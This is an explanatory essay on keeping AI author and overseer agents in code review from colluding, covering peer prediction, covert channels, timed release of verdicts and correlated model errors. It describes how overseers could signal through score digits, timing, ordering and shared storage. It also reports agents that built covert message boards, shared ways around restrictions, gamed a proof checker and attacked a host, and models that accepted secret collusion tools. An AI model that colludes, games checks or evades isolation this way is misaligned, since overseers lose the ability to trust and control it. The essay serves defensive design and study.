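The authorities can vary how closely they check each monitor instead of varying pay. This is fairer, because an honest monitor loses nothing by being checked, and a monitor would find it harder to prove to an agent how closely it is checked than how much it is paid. Ortner and Chassang compare it to a New York police operation called Ampscam, in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, so contractors couldn't tell which inspectors were cheap to bribe and which were police.

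### How far the bribery model fits AI systems

A company can keep secrets from its agents more easily than a government can from its citizens. Ortner and Chassang assume that monitors can't prove to agents what their incentives are, and a company can come close to making this true by controlling what the overseer sends. Even if some contact is possible, an overseer with a low reward has a reason to claim a high one, so the author can't simply believe what the overseer tells it.

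The model also assumes that the author can pay a bribe and that the monitor will keep the bargain, which fits AI systems less well. An AI author has no money to offer, and a promise of future leniency is worth little when the company deletes both contexts and assigns partners at random. The overseer's reward is also less concrete than a salary. Developers use rewards to shape an AI's behaviour during training, but an instance reviewing a change usually earns nothing it could lose. Random secret rewards therefore make most sense during training, or for agents that have a budget or score they try to protect.

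The model also applies only if the two parties want different things. An inspector wants a high bribe and a polluter wants to pay a low one, so uncertainty about the price can prevent a deal. Two AI instances that share an aim have no price to negotiate, so the overseer would approve the bad change without a bribe, whatever reward the company had offered it.

### Paying reviewers for agreement

Rewarding honesty is difficult when nobody knows the right answer. *Peer prediction* schemes score each reviewer by comparing its reports with those of other reviewers. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a scheme that rewards only agreement beyond what chance would produce. If all agreement were rewarded, reviewers could earn the reward by approving everything.

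In code review, for example, overseer 1 could review changes A and B while overseer 2 reviews B, C and D. Both report a fault in B, so each earns 1 point for agreeing. The program then compares their verdicts on the changes they didn't share and subtracts the fraction that match. Overseer 1 passed A, while overseer 2 passed C but reported a fault in D, so one of the two comparisons matches and each overseer is left with 0.5 points. If both had approved everything, each would have earned 1 point for B and lost 1 because both comparisons matched, for a total of 0.

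Careful work earns a higher reward than careless work. When half of the changes are faulty, two honest overseers that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on a shared change 82% of the time. They would match on unrelated changes 50% of the time, so their average reward is the difference, 0.32. At 70% accuracy it is only 0.08. The reward also shrinks when faults are rare, which weakens the incentive at a company whose code is mostly sound. If one change in ten is faulty, overseers with 90% accuracy earn about 0.12.

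The scheme depends on hiding which changes the overseers share. If two overseers knew, they could earn the full point without reading any code by agreeing on the shared change and disagreeing on the rest. Shnayder and colleagues therefore suggest that the program choose at random, after handing out the work, which tasks to use for the reward and which for the deduction. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that reviewers don't know who else has the same task.

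Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that under these conditions, if reviewers cannot tell tasks apart before examining them, honest, careful reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. Random guessing by everyone is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing. It stops being an equilibrium if each reviewer has any chance at all of being compared with a trusted reviewer who does the work properly. The others don't need to know who the trusted reviewer is.

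### Agreed strategies that still pay

If all reviewers report the opposite of what they find, they earn exactly as much as they would by reporting honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky, and engineers would soon notice that working code kept coming back with objections. Trusted reviewers reduce the reward for this strategy, but a few of them aren't enough to stop it. If one comparison in ten is with an equally accurate honest reviewer, reversing every report still earns 80% of the normal reward, and an agent that switches to honest reporting while the others keep reversing theirs earns less.

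A more practical problem is that reviewers can earn more by giving the company less information when a scale has more than two grades. If reviewers use four grades of code quality equally often, two honest reviewers might give the same grade half the time, compared with 25% by chance, and earn the difference, 0.25. If both instead report only "good" for the upper two grades and "bad" for the lower two, they might agree 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and earn 0.30.

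Merging grades pays more than honesty when neighbouring grades tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses and found this pattern in most questions with three or more grades. Their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism removes the advantage by also paying for pairs of different grades that occur together more often than chance. In the example, honest reviewers would then earn 0.30 as well. Merging grades can still pay as much as honesty, because the mechanism guarantees only that no strategy pays more than honesty and that reporting without looking pays less.

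Overseers can also agree on something other than quality. If every overseer judged changes by whether they were longer than usual, and half the changes were, the overseers would always agree. They would earn 0.5 each, more than the 0.32 they could earn through careful work. Hiding the overlap doesn't help, because length is visible in every change. Shnayder and colleagues cite Gao and others, who raised this problem in 2016 and suggested checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected such checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. The checks seem worth the effort for AI overseers that tend to notice the same surface features.

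Peer prediction also assumes that reviewers care only about their reward. A diner who wants to send customers to a friend's restaurant may give it a good rating whatever the reward. An overseer that wants a bad change to ship may likewise approve it, so peer prediction works better against lazy overseers than against disloyal ones.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of one model's answer, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer. The second model earns a score for how much its answer helped:

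score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The *source* is the model earning the score, and the *target* is the model whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 20% to 40%, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. Targets earn nothing, so a model told it was only a target would have no incentive to give a useful answer. The program doesn't tell the models which role they have, and in practice it uses each answer in both roles.

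The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and had a 135-million-parameter expert score them. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, about 50 times the expert's size.

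In a further test, AI judges were worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked with a size difference of more than 100 times. It took 20 to 80 hours of processor time for a run of about 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a standard judge.

These results are promising for detecting a model that deceives alone. The formal guarantees also cover one participant deceiving while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion among participants as a challenging problem that needs further research. In the training experiment, three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so a deceptive answer stood out because it predicted the others' answers poorly. Models that all deceived in the same way could predict each other well, and the score rewards predictability whether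 or not the answers are true.

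## Restricting channels and timing

The measures so far limit what the author and overseer know when a review begins. During the review, they can still affect each other through the verdict, shared files and services, and the timing of their actions. The company needs a verdict, so it can't cut all contact, but it can reduce how much information passes through each channel.

### Three places where information can pass

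Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who wants to run another person's program on private data, such as a tax program on a year's accounts. The program might pass the data to the program's owner. If it calculated the taxes badly, the customer would have the wrong results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

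Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program can leave information in *storage* that its owner reads later. It can use a *legitimate channel*, an output the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service. Or it can use what he named a *covert channel*, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed. Security researchers now apply the term to storage as well, and use it for any path that carries information although nobody built it for communication.

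Code review has all three.

| Where information can pass | Example in code review | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted messages | The verdict and its objections | A narrow format, and a third system that rewrites any free text |
| Timing and order | The minute at which a verdict arrives | Release in batches on a fixed schedule |
| Shared storage | A notes folder or a test server | Separate or read-only storage for each instance |

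Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. He dismissed it as impractical, since even opening a file involves the operating system. The designer therefore has to list the channels and deal with each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and missed channels are still the main weakness of the approach.

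### Narrowing the verdict

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so an approve-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit and a score from 1 to 100 carries at most about 6.6.

Suppose an overseer tried to pass the author a 40-bit message, which is long enough to spell any eight letters or pick out one of 1.1 trillion possibilities. The number of verdicts it would need depends on their format.

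| Format of the verdict | Bits per verdict, at most | Verdicts needed for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 100 | 6.6 | 7 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 18 |
| Approve or reject | 1 | 40 |

(Six scores from 1 to 100 fall just short, with only 1.0 trillion combinations.) A single written comment of a few paragraphs could hold the whole message, because the comment can be worded in far more than a trillion ways.

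Narrow formats also make it harder for an overseer to send a message without giving wrong verdicts. If it uses its approve-or-reject verdicts to send a message unrelated to the code, about half of them will be wrong. If engineers recheck one review in twenty, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 wrong verdicts (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a score from 1 to 100, the overseer may not have to give any wrong verdicts. If the company ships everything that scores above 50, it treats an 83 and an 87 alike, so the overseer can use the last digit for its message. The company should therefore drop any precision that it doesn't act on.

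Limiting overseers to an approve-or-reject verdict matters most when each verdict comes from a fresh instance. An overseer that the company deletes after one verdict can send only one bit. Forty such overseers could send one bit each, but each would need to know which bit of the message to send, and the company does not tell them how they are numbered.

These restrictions don't end coordination. Even at one bit per verdict, an overseer with a long memory and a hundred reviews a day can send 40 bits in less than half a day. The message may also be much shorter. If two agents already share a pair of plans from training, one bit is enough to choose between them. Approval of a bad change, which is what a colluding author most wants from its overseer, also takes only one bit, and the company can't remove that bit without abolishing the review.

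The restriction also limits only the overseer's side of the exchange. The overseer's reply can be cut to a single bit, but the author communicates through the change itself, which may run to hundreds of lines and could contain a long message. The one-bit reply prevents the two from negotiating, but an overseer already inclined to help could still follow a suggestion in that message.

### Rewriting what has to be longer

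An author that receives only "rejected" has to guess what to fix. The company can provide more detail by giving the overseer a form with three fields: the verdict, one of 16 types of fault, and a line number between 1 and 1,000. An ordinary program turns the entries into a sentence, such as "Rejected: a disabled test at line 212". The form carries about 15 bits (1 + 4 + 10), so three reviews could hold the 40-bit message, which would take 40 reviews with approve-or-reject verdicts alone. But an engineer can check whether line 212 contains a disabled test, which makes the fields harder to misuse than the last digit of a score.

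Lampson proposed a similar arrangement for the bill. Restricting its form would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and the customer could cut it further by computing the bill from published prices, much as firms do when they send a purchase order. He called the general principle *masking*, meaning that the customer determines everything the confined program puts into a channel. In the code-review company, the program that writes the sentence likewise determines the overseer's wording.

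Some objections don't fit a form, for instance that a design will be hard to maintain. The company can let the overseer explain these in free text and have a third system restate the explanation before the author reads it. If the third system is a language model, it should come from a different developer, so that it is less likely to share the overseer's habits. A faithful rewrite changes the overseer's wording but preserves its choice of which objections to raise, such as three minor points out of ten. Armstrong's results on disguising authorship also suggest caution, because a classifier trained on rewritten passages could still identify nearly all the sources.

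### Signals in the spectrum auctions

Auctions of radio frequencies in the United States show how people use spare digits. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling wireless licences in multi-round auctions. Companies could bid on any number of licences in each round, after which the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. The auction ended when a round passed without a new bid, so rivals had reason to divide the licences among themselves early, while prices were low.

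Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 markets. Bidders specified bids to the dollar, even though bids were often in the millions. The last three digits could carry about 10 bits of information and cost a bidder at most $999. Each market had a number of up to three digits, so a bidder could identify any market by ending a bid with its number.

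In one case, the companies USWest and McLeod were both bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the highest bid for Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. USWest had not been bidding for Waterloo, but now bid $313,378 for it. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was a response to its bidding for Rochester, and it had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to win Waterloo back. McLeod bid for Rochester once more. USWest then made a bid ending in 378 in another market that McLeod wanted, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

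Six of the 153 bidders regularly made bids of this kind. They won 476 licences, about 40% of the available spectrum weighted by population. On two of the three frequency blocks, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. On the third, which the FCC had reserved for small companies, they paid about the same as other bidders, but less after Cramton and Schwartz controlled for market characteristics.

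The signals' share of the saving is harder to estimate. Prices in the markets where the signals appeared were not appreciably lower than elsewhere. Cramton and Schwartz give two reasons why the signals could still have reduced prices. Bidders probably used them where competition was fiercest, and the threat of a signal could have lowered prices in markets where nobody had to send one. Both reasons are plausible, but they make the signals' effect hard to test. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the US Department of Justice on the matter, stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some of the patterns may be coincidence.

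The FCC responded by making bidders in later auctions click on one of nine amounts instead of typing their own. A single bid could then carry about 3.2 bits, too few to identify one of 493 markets, although three bids together still could (9³ = 729 combinations). The FCC also experimented with anonymous bidding, which conceals who made a bid. Bajari and Yeo (2008) write in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that the new rules make bidders' actions less visible and limit the bids they can submit.

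Removing the digits doesn't prevent retaliation because, as Cramton and Schwartz point out, a bid in a rival's market can be a clear warning without any number attached. But the rival has to know who sent the warning to understand it, and anonymity hides the sender. Similarly, even an AI overseer that can only approve or reject could send a warning by rejecting sound work. If the verdicts are anonymous, the work's author can't tell such a warning from a stranger's ordinary mistake.

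### Releasing verdicts on a schedule

An approve-or-reject verdict can carry extra information in its timing. Suppose an overseer may reply at any time within an hour, and the author can see the minute the reply arrives. The choice among 60 minutes carries up to 5.9 bits. Adding the one-bit verdict brings the total to as much as 6.9 bits, slightly more than a score from 1 to 100 that arrives at a fixed time. A company that replaces scores with approve-or-reject verdicts but doesn't restrict reply times may therefore not reduce how much information an overseer can send.

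The order in which an overseer returns its verdicts can also carry information. An overseer that reviews ten changes and can return them in any order has 3.6 million orders to choose from, which amounts to 21.8 bits, while the ten binary verdicts carry only 10 bits.

A program between the two agents can remove both.

1. Each overseer hands its verdict to the program as soon as it has finished.
2. The program holds all verdicts until a fixed time, such as noon.
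3. It shuffles them and releases them together, without recording when each one came in.
4. If a verdict is missing at the deadline, the program sends the change to an engineer and doesn't wait for the next batch.

The fourth step is necessary because an overseer that could choose between the noon batch and the four o'clock batch could use that choice to send another bit. The channel can still carry more than one bit, because a missed deadline is a third possible outcome besides approval and rejection. But the overseer can't use that outcome without bringing in a human.

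Lampson called this kind of control *enforcement*. He said it may require deliberately slowing a program down, and he expected it to be demanding. If reviews are released in batches every four hours, a finished review waits two hours on average, which is tolerable for a new feature but a problem for an urgent repair. His less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. If the program releases verdicts every 15 minutes, an overseer with an hour to reply can choose among only four release times, so the timing carries 2 bits instead of a possible 5.9.

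Random delays are less reliable than fixed timing. Lampson pointed out that, with suitable coding, a program can get a message through a noisy channel as long as it has any effect on the channel. Noise reduces how fast information passes, so random delays would slow coordination, much as a narrower verdict does.

Batching messages also reduces the number of exchanges. Two agents that can reply within seconds might go through hundreds of rounds in a day, but only six if messages are delivered every four hours.

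### Storage that instances share

Storage is the least limited of the three channels, because a file can hold a message of any length until someone reads it. Lampson thought fairly simple techniques would stop programs from misusing storage once the designer had found all of it. One of his remedies was to give a confined program its own copy of a file whenever another program tries to change the original, so that neither can learn from the file what the other is doing.

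The company can do the same by giving every overseer a read-only copy of the code and a private folder for notes, which the company deletes afterwards. It is harder to find everything else that several instances can write to, such as ticket labels, test servers, log files, and the services from which agents download software.

Under Lampson's *transitivity* rule, any program that a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer not to leak. An overseer that may use a search tool, a test runner and a download service is therefore only as isolated as the least isolated of them. Running the overseer in a sealed environment does not isolate it if one of its tools keeps a record that other agents can see.

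#### The message board and the wiki

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 showed that this can happen in practice. In July the company ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices to read the transcripts.

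More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. Most of the later messages were about ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

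These agents formed a group larger than most companies, even though they had no instruction to communicate and OpenAI had built no channel for it. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable, but these basic facts don't depend on fine judgements. The agents were not author and overseer, however, and many had a particular reason to look for help because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

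The second incident happened earlier, in mid-June, but became public only in September. OpenAI agents on a web-research test were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. Clark, in the AI newsletter *Import AI 472*, reports that they left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they asked one another for answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used. Fortune (2026) noted that in both this incident and the July one, the agents turned a service with another purpose into a message board.

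Any state that one instance can change and another can observe is a channel, whatever its purpose. Labels such as "read-only" or "isolated" describe what an engineer intended, which may not match how the system behaves. Engineers can test for channels by making a harmless change from inside one instance's environment and looking for it from inside another's, for every service that both can reach. This only covers services the engineers have thought of, so it is safer to start each environment with no outside access and add services one at a time.

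METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. Clark reports that after the wiki became public, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for when and how it discloses such incidents. Disclosure would help other developers look for the same weakness in their own systems, but it doesn't separate agents from one another.

Even deliberately shared storage can spread bad behaviour quickly. Clark also describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, a public board, private messages and a library of accepted solutions. After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Its solution went into the library, others copied the trick, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems were counted as solved. About 24% of the agents refused to cheat and protested, but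 nobody was reading the reports they filed. A company that lets its overseers learn from a shared collection of past reviews runs the same risk, because other overseers could copy one lenient review.

### Whether models use a private channel

The OpenAI agents made their own channel. Two groups of researchers have studied the simpler case in which agents receive one.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that divide up work, such as the open tickets in a software project. The agents discuss who should take what, then each agent chooses. All agents talk on one public channel in the control condition. In the second condition, two randomly chosen agents also get a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. Nineteen models went through both conditions with the same ten sets of tasks.

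The first measure is based on the agents' actions. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the best reward it could have had, given everyone else's choices, and the reward it got. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the others have an average regret of 3 points and the pair has an average of 1, the coalition advantage is 2. For 11 of the 19 models (57.89%), this advantage was larger with the private channel than without it.

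That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any increase above zero. If the private channel made no difference, chance alone would produce an increase in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 models 32% of the time. In Nakamura and colleagues' own test, the average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it could easily be zero. But when they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, which chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

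For the second measure, another model, GPT-5.4, read the agents' conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5, using three differently worded sets of instructions. The private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the effect is almost certainly real, but it is small. Ratings rose by a full point or more for only two models, and on one version of the scale a rating of 2 still means coordination that could be normal cooperation.

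The two measures hardly agreed about which models were worst. Some pairs planned together but made the same choices they would have made anyway, while others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Engineers who only read messages would miss the second kind. The private channel also gave the pair both secrecy and more opportunity to talk, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A cautious conclusion for the company is that an extra channel makes agents talk more like a coalition, but there is no reliable sign so far that it makes them act like one unless somebody asks them to.

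In a further test, a monitor checked the private messages of pairs instructed to favour themselves and reported any side arrangements on the public channel. The pairs' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let the models decide whether to have a channel. Four agents play a game, and one of them is offered a secret tool, either a private line to a partner of its choice or advice for the two of them. The agent is told explicitly that the tool is unfair to the other players. Declining carries no penalty, and the tool works only if the partner also accepts.

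Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without the word "unfair", these two accepted them in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the tool. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were sensitive to wording in the same way. Nobody labels a shared folder in a company's systems as unfair, so an overseer's refusal of an obviously improper offer is little evidence of what it would do with an ordinary one.

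One of the games, Liar's Bar, resembles oversight. Players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. The partners challenged 97.6% of the time before they had a private line and 30.7% of the time afterwards, and their average score per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. Nearly three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. This part of the study used only four small models, and code review may not reward winning the way a game does.

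GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private line, but only 30% of those offers led to a working one, mostly because it had picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused. A pool that mixes models from several developers may therefore contain some that refuse such offers. When the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool, acceptance fell to 16% or less among the eight larger models. A sentence about private contact with authors is easy to add to the overseer's instructions and would probably help, but three of the four small models accepted more than half the time despite the warning in the offer.

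## Coordination that needs no communication

The author and the overseer can behave as if they had an agreement even after the company has closed every channel it knows of. Suppose the author hands over one locked change, the overseer returns one verdict on a schedule, and the company deletes both contexts afterwards. The two may still arrive at the same choice independently, because one option stands out to both, training gave them the same habits, or each works out what the other will do.

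### Choices that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling described the first possibility in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two had no way to arrange it beforehand. Any time and place would work if both people chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A choice that people make because they expect others to make it too is called a *focal point*.

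Even a moderate shared preference for one option makes two people much more likely to match. If two people each name a whole number from 1 to 10 at random, they match 10% of the time. If each names 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, they match with probability 0.6² + 0.4²/9, or about 38%.

Theorists have several explanations of how people coordinate without communicating, two of which appear in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). In *level-k* reasoning, a player imagines a naive partner who picks whatever comes to mind, then chooses the best reply to that partner's pick. In *team reasoning*, each player asks which choice would be best for the pair if both made it.

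What stands out depends on who is choosing. Grand Central is an obvious meeting place only to someone who knows New York. For a language model, what stands out depends mostly on training, so models trained on similar text will probably settle on similar choices. Researchers have begun to study focal points in language models, but it is unclear how far such coordination would carry over to a review, where nobody has asked the models to match each other's answers.

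### Copies of one model

Instances of the same model can make matching choices without looking for a focal point, because training has given them the same inclinations. The author and overseer have different instructions and do different work, so a shared habit matters only if it affects both jobs. For example, training might incline a model both to disable awkward tests and to accept disabled tests. The author and overseer would then cooperate in effect, though neither had considered the other.

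A more capable instance might reason explicitly that the other, as a copy of itself, will choose as it does. Two such agents might meet only once, with the same scores as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both are certain to make the same choice, each gets 3 points if they keep silent about the other's fault and 1 point if they report it, so silence looks better.

Researchers in *decision theory*, the study of how to choose rationally, have long disputed whether this is good reasoning. It is sound under *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent takes it. It fails under *causal decision theory*, which counts only what the action causes, because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Reporting is then better whatever the other copy does, since it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other stays silent and 1 instead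 of 0 if the other reports.

Defenders of the copy argument point out that two agents who accept it get 3 points each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal theorist can agree and still say that each agent who got 3 points passed up 2 more, since its partner was staying silent anyway.

The copy argument can also hold for imperfect copies. Let *r* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Silence then earns 3r on average and reporting earns r + 5(1 − r), so silence earns more if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the company raises the reward for reporting alone from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 9/11, or about 82%. For exact copies, r is 1, so silence earns 3 and reporting earns 1, however large the reward for reporting alone.

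A company would therefore prefer overseers that reason causally in one-off reviews, but it can't assume that a trained model follows either theory consistently.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on very capable systems

Drexler set off an argument about this in 2022 when he posted his conditions for disrupting collusion on a forum for AI safety researchers. He was answering people who dismissed designs with several AI systems because they believed very capable systems would always collude. He claimed that some arrangements resist collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute his claim.

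Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine twenty systems, much more intelligent than the people relying on them, that would each do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it hubris to expect people to talk them out of cooperating. Each system could model a range of possible partners and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. The systems wouldn't need similar goals, since any two can gain from a deal unless their goals are direct opposites. People couldn't join the arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough.

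In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". He also objected to picturing the systems as twenty minds with plans of their own. He argued that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without pursuing lasting goals, and gave the example of a language model, which can simulate an agent even though it is trained only to predict text. That example fits the models of 2022 better than today's, which developers also train to complete long tasks as agents.

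Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include one that betrays the others, but he cared about the systems that current training methods produce. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted they would be useful enough to matter. Drexler thought these weaker systems could do a great deal, including engineering design and testing one another's plans for weaknesses.

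Drexler is right that no number of counterexamples can disprove the claim that "some arrangements work." But a company has to choose a particular arrangement, and it can't conclude that its design is safe just because no one has proved that collusion is inevitable. Adam Jermyn made a similar point in the discussion, saying he thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it.

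Drexler conceded that for some purposes a designer must treat several copies as a single source of information. He still expected restrictions to help. Copies that can't exchange messages can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and without a common clock they can't synchronize their actions. Many roles, such as designer and tester, also call for systems that aren't copies.

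Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the systems are agents with goals beyond the task and can predict each other accurately from little information. It explains why they would want to cooperate but not how they would settle on one plan without contact. In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is a single move, whereas twenty systems with different jobs would have to pick the same scheme from many. They might find a focal point, but that is an extra assumption. Drexler's argument assumes that designers can control information and obtain systems that really differ. It provides no test of whether a given set of systems differs enough.

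Another participant took a position between the two, saying that collusion could become very unlikely with many systems and careful design. In an unconstrained two-player game such as debate, however, the participant thought its probability would approach certainty as the players became more capable. The participant did not say how many systems would be enough. A rough calculation shows why adding systems might help. If each of twenty overseers independently goes along with probability 0.9, all twenty go along only about 12% of the time.

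The same participant favoured jobs in which a bad contribution from an AI can only waste time. For example, an AI might suggest where a search program should look for a solution, while the program's own logic guarantees that any solution it returns is correct. This avoids the question of collusion, but only for problems whose solutions a program can check.

### When overseers share a disposition

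The figure of 12% depends on independence, as does the q^k rule for drawing several overseers. Let *c* be the probability that all k overseers share one disposition towards a bad change, so that either all of them go along or none does. The change then gets through with probability q, however many overseers read it. Otherwise they decide independently, and it gets through with probability q^k. The overall probability is

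cq + (1 − c)q^k.

With q = 0.3, k = 3 and c = 0.5, this is 0.15 + 0.0135, or about 16%, compared with 2.7% for independent overseers.

| Probability of a shared disposition (c), with q = 0.3 | 3 overseers | 5 overseers | 10 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The term cq doesn't contain k, so adding overseers can't bring the failure rate below cq. Going from three overseers to ten at c = 0.5 lowers the failure rate by just over one percentage point, while cutting c to 0.1 with the same three overseers removes two thirds of the failures. To get the failure rate below 1% at q = 0.3, the company needs c under about 3%.

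*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for models that answer questions. It assumes that all models fail together on a question with probability π, and otherwise err independently, each with probability α. The probability that all *m* models are wrong is then π + (1 − π)α^m, which cannot fall below π however many models are added. Chen looked for such a floor in real results and found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%.

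*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes the dependence differently. Each model's result on a question combines a factor common to all models with one of its own, and the model errs if the total falls below a threshold. On this account, the chance that every model errs keeps shrinking towards zero as the pool grows. Chen fitted a version of it to the mathematics results, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the observed share. All 67 failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, a range that is still entirely above the prediction.

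A company can't calculate this floor from the correlation between pairs of overseers, which is what most studies report. Suppose three overseers each miss half of all faults, and the correlation between every pair is zero. If the number of overseers that miss a given fault is always odd, a quarter of faults get past all three. If that number is always even, no fault gets past all three.

The company therefore has to plant faults and count how often every overseer misses the same one, which takes a lot of faults. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model missed, but the true rate of shared failure could still be as high as about 3%. The answer options also made the models look more independent than they were. When Chen asked 79 of the questions again without answer options, which code review also lacks, every model failed the same 10.

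### How alike the models' mistakes are

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. If two models are each 90% accurate and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). An existing measure divides the observed agreement above this chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it, so an observed 91% gives 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to every option.

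Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet when the same questions had answer options and a key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. An overseer from another developer may therefore also be lenient if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it oversees.

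*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second set, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8 more.

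The same paper simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Part of that gap is harmless, because firms that judge well should agree about unsuitable applicants.

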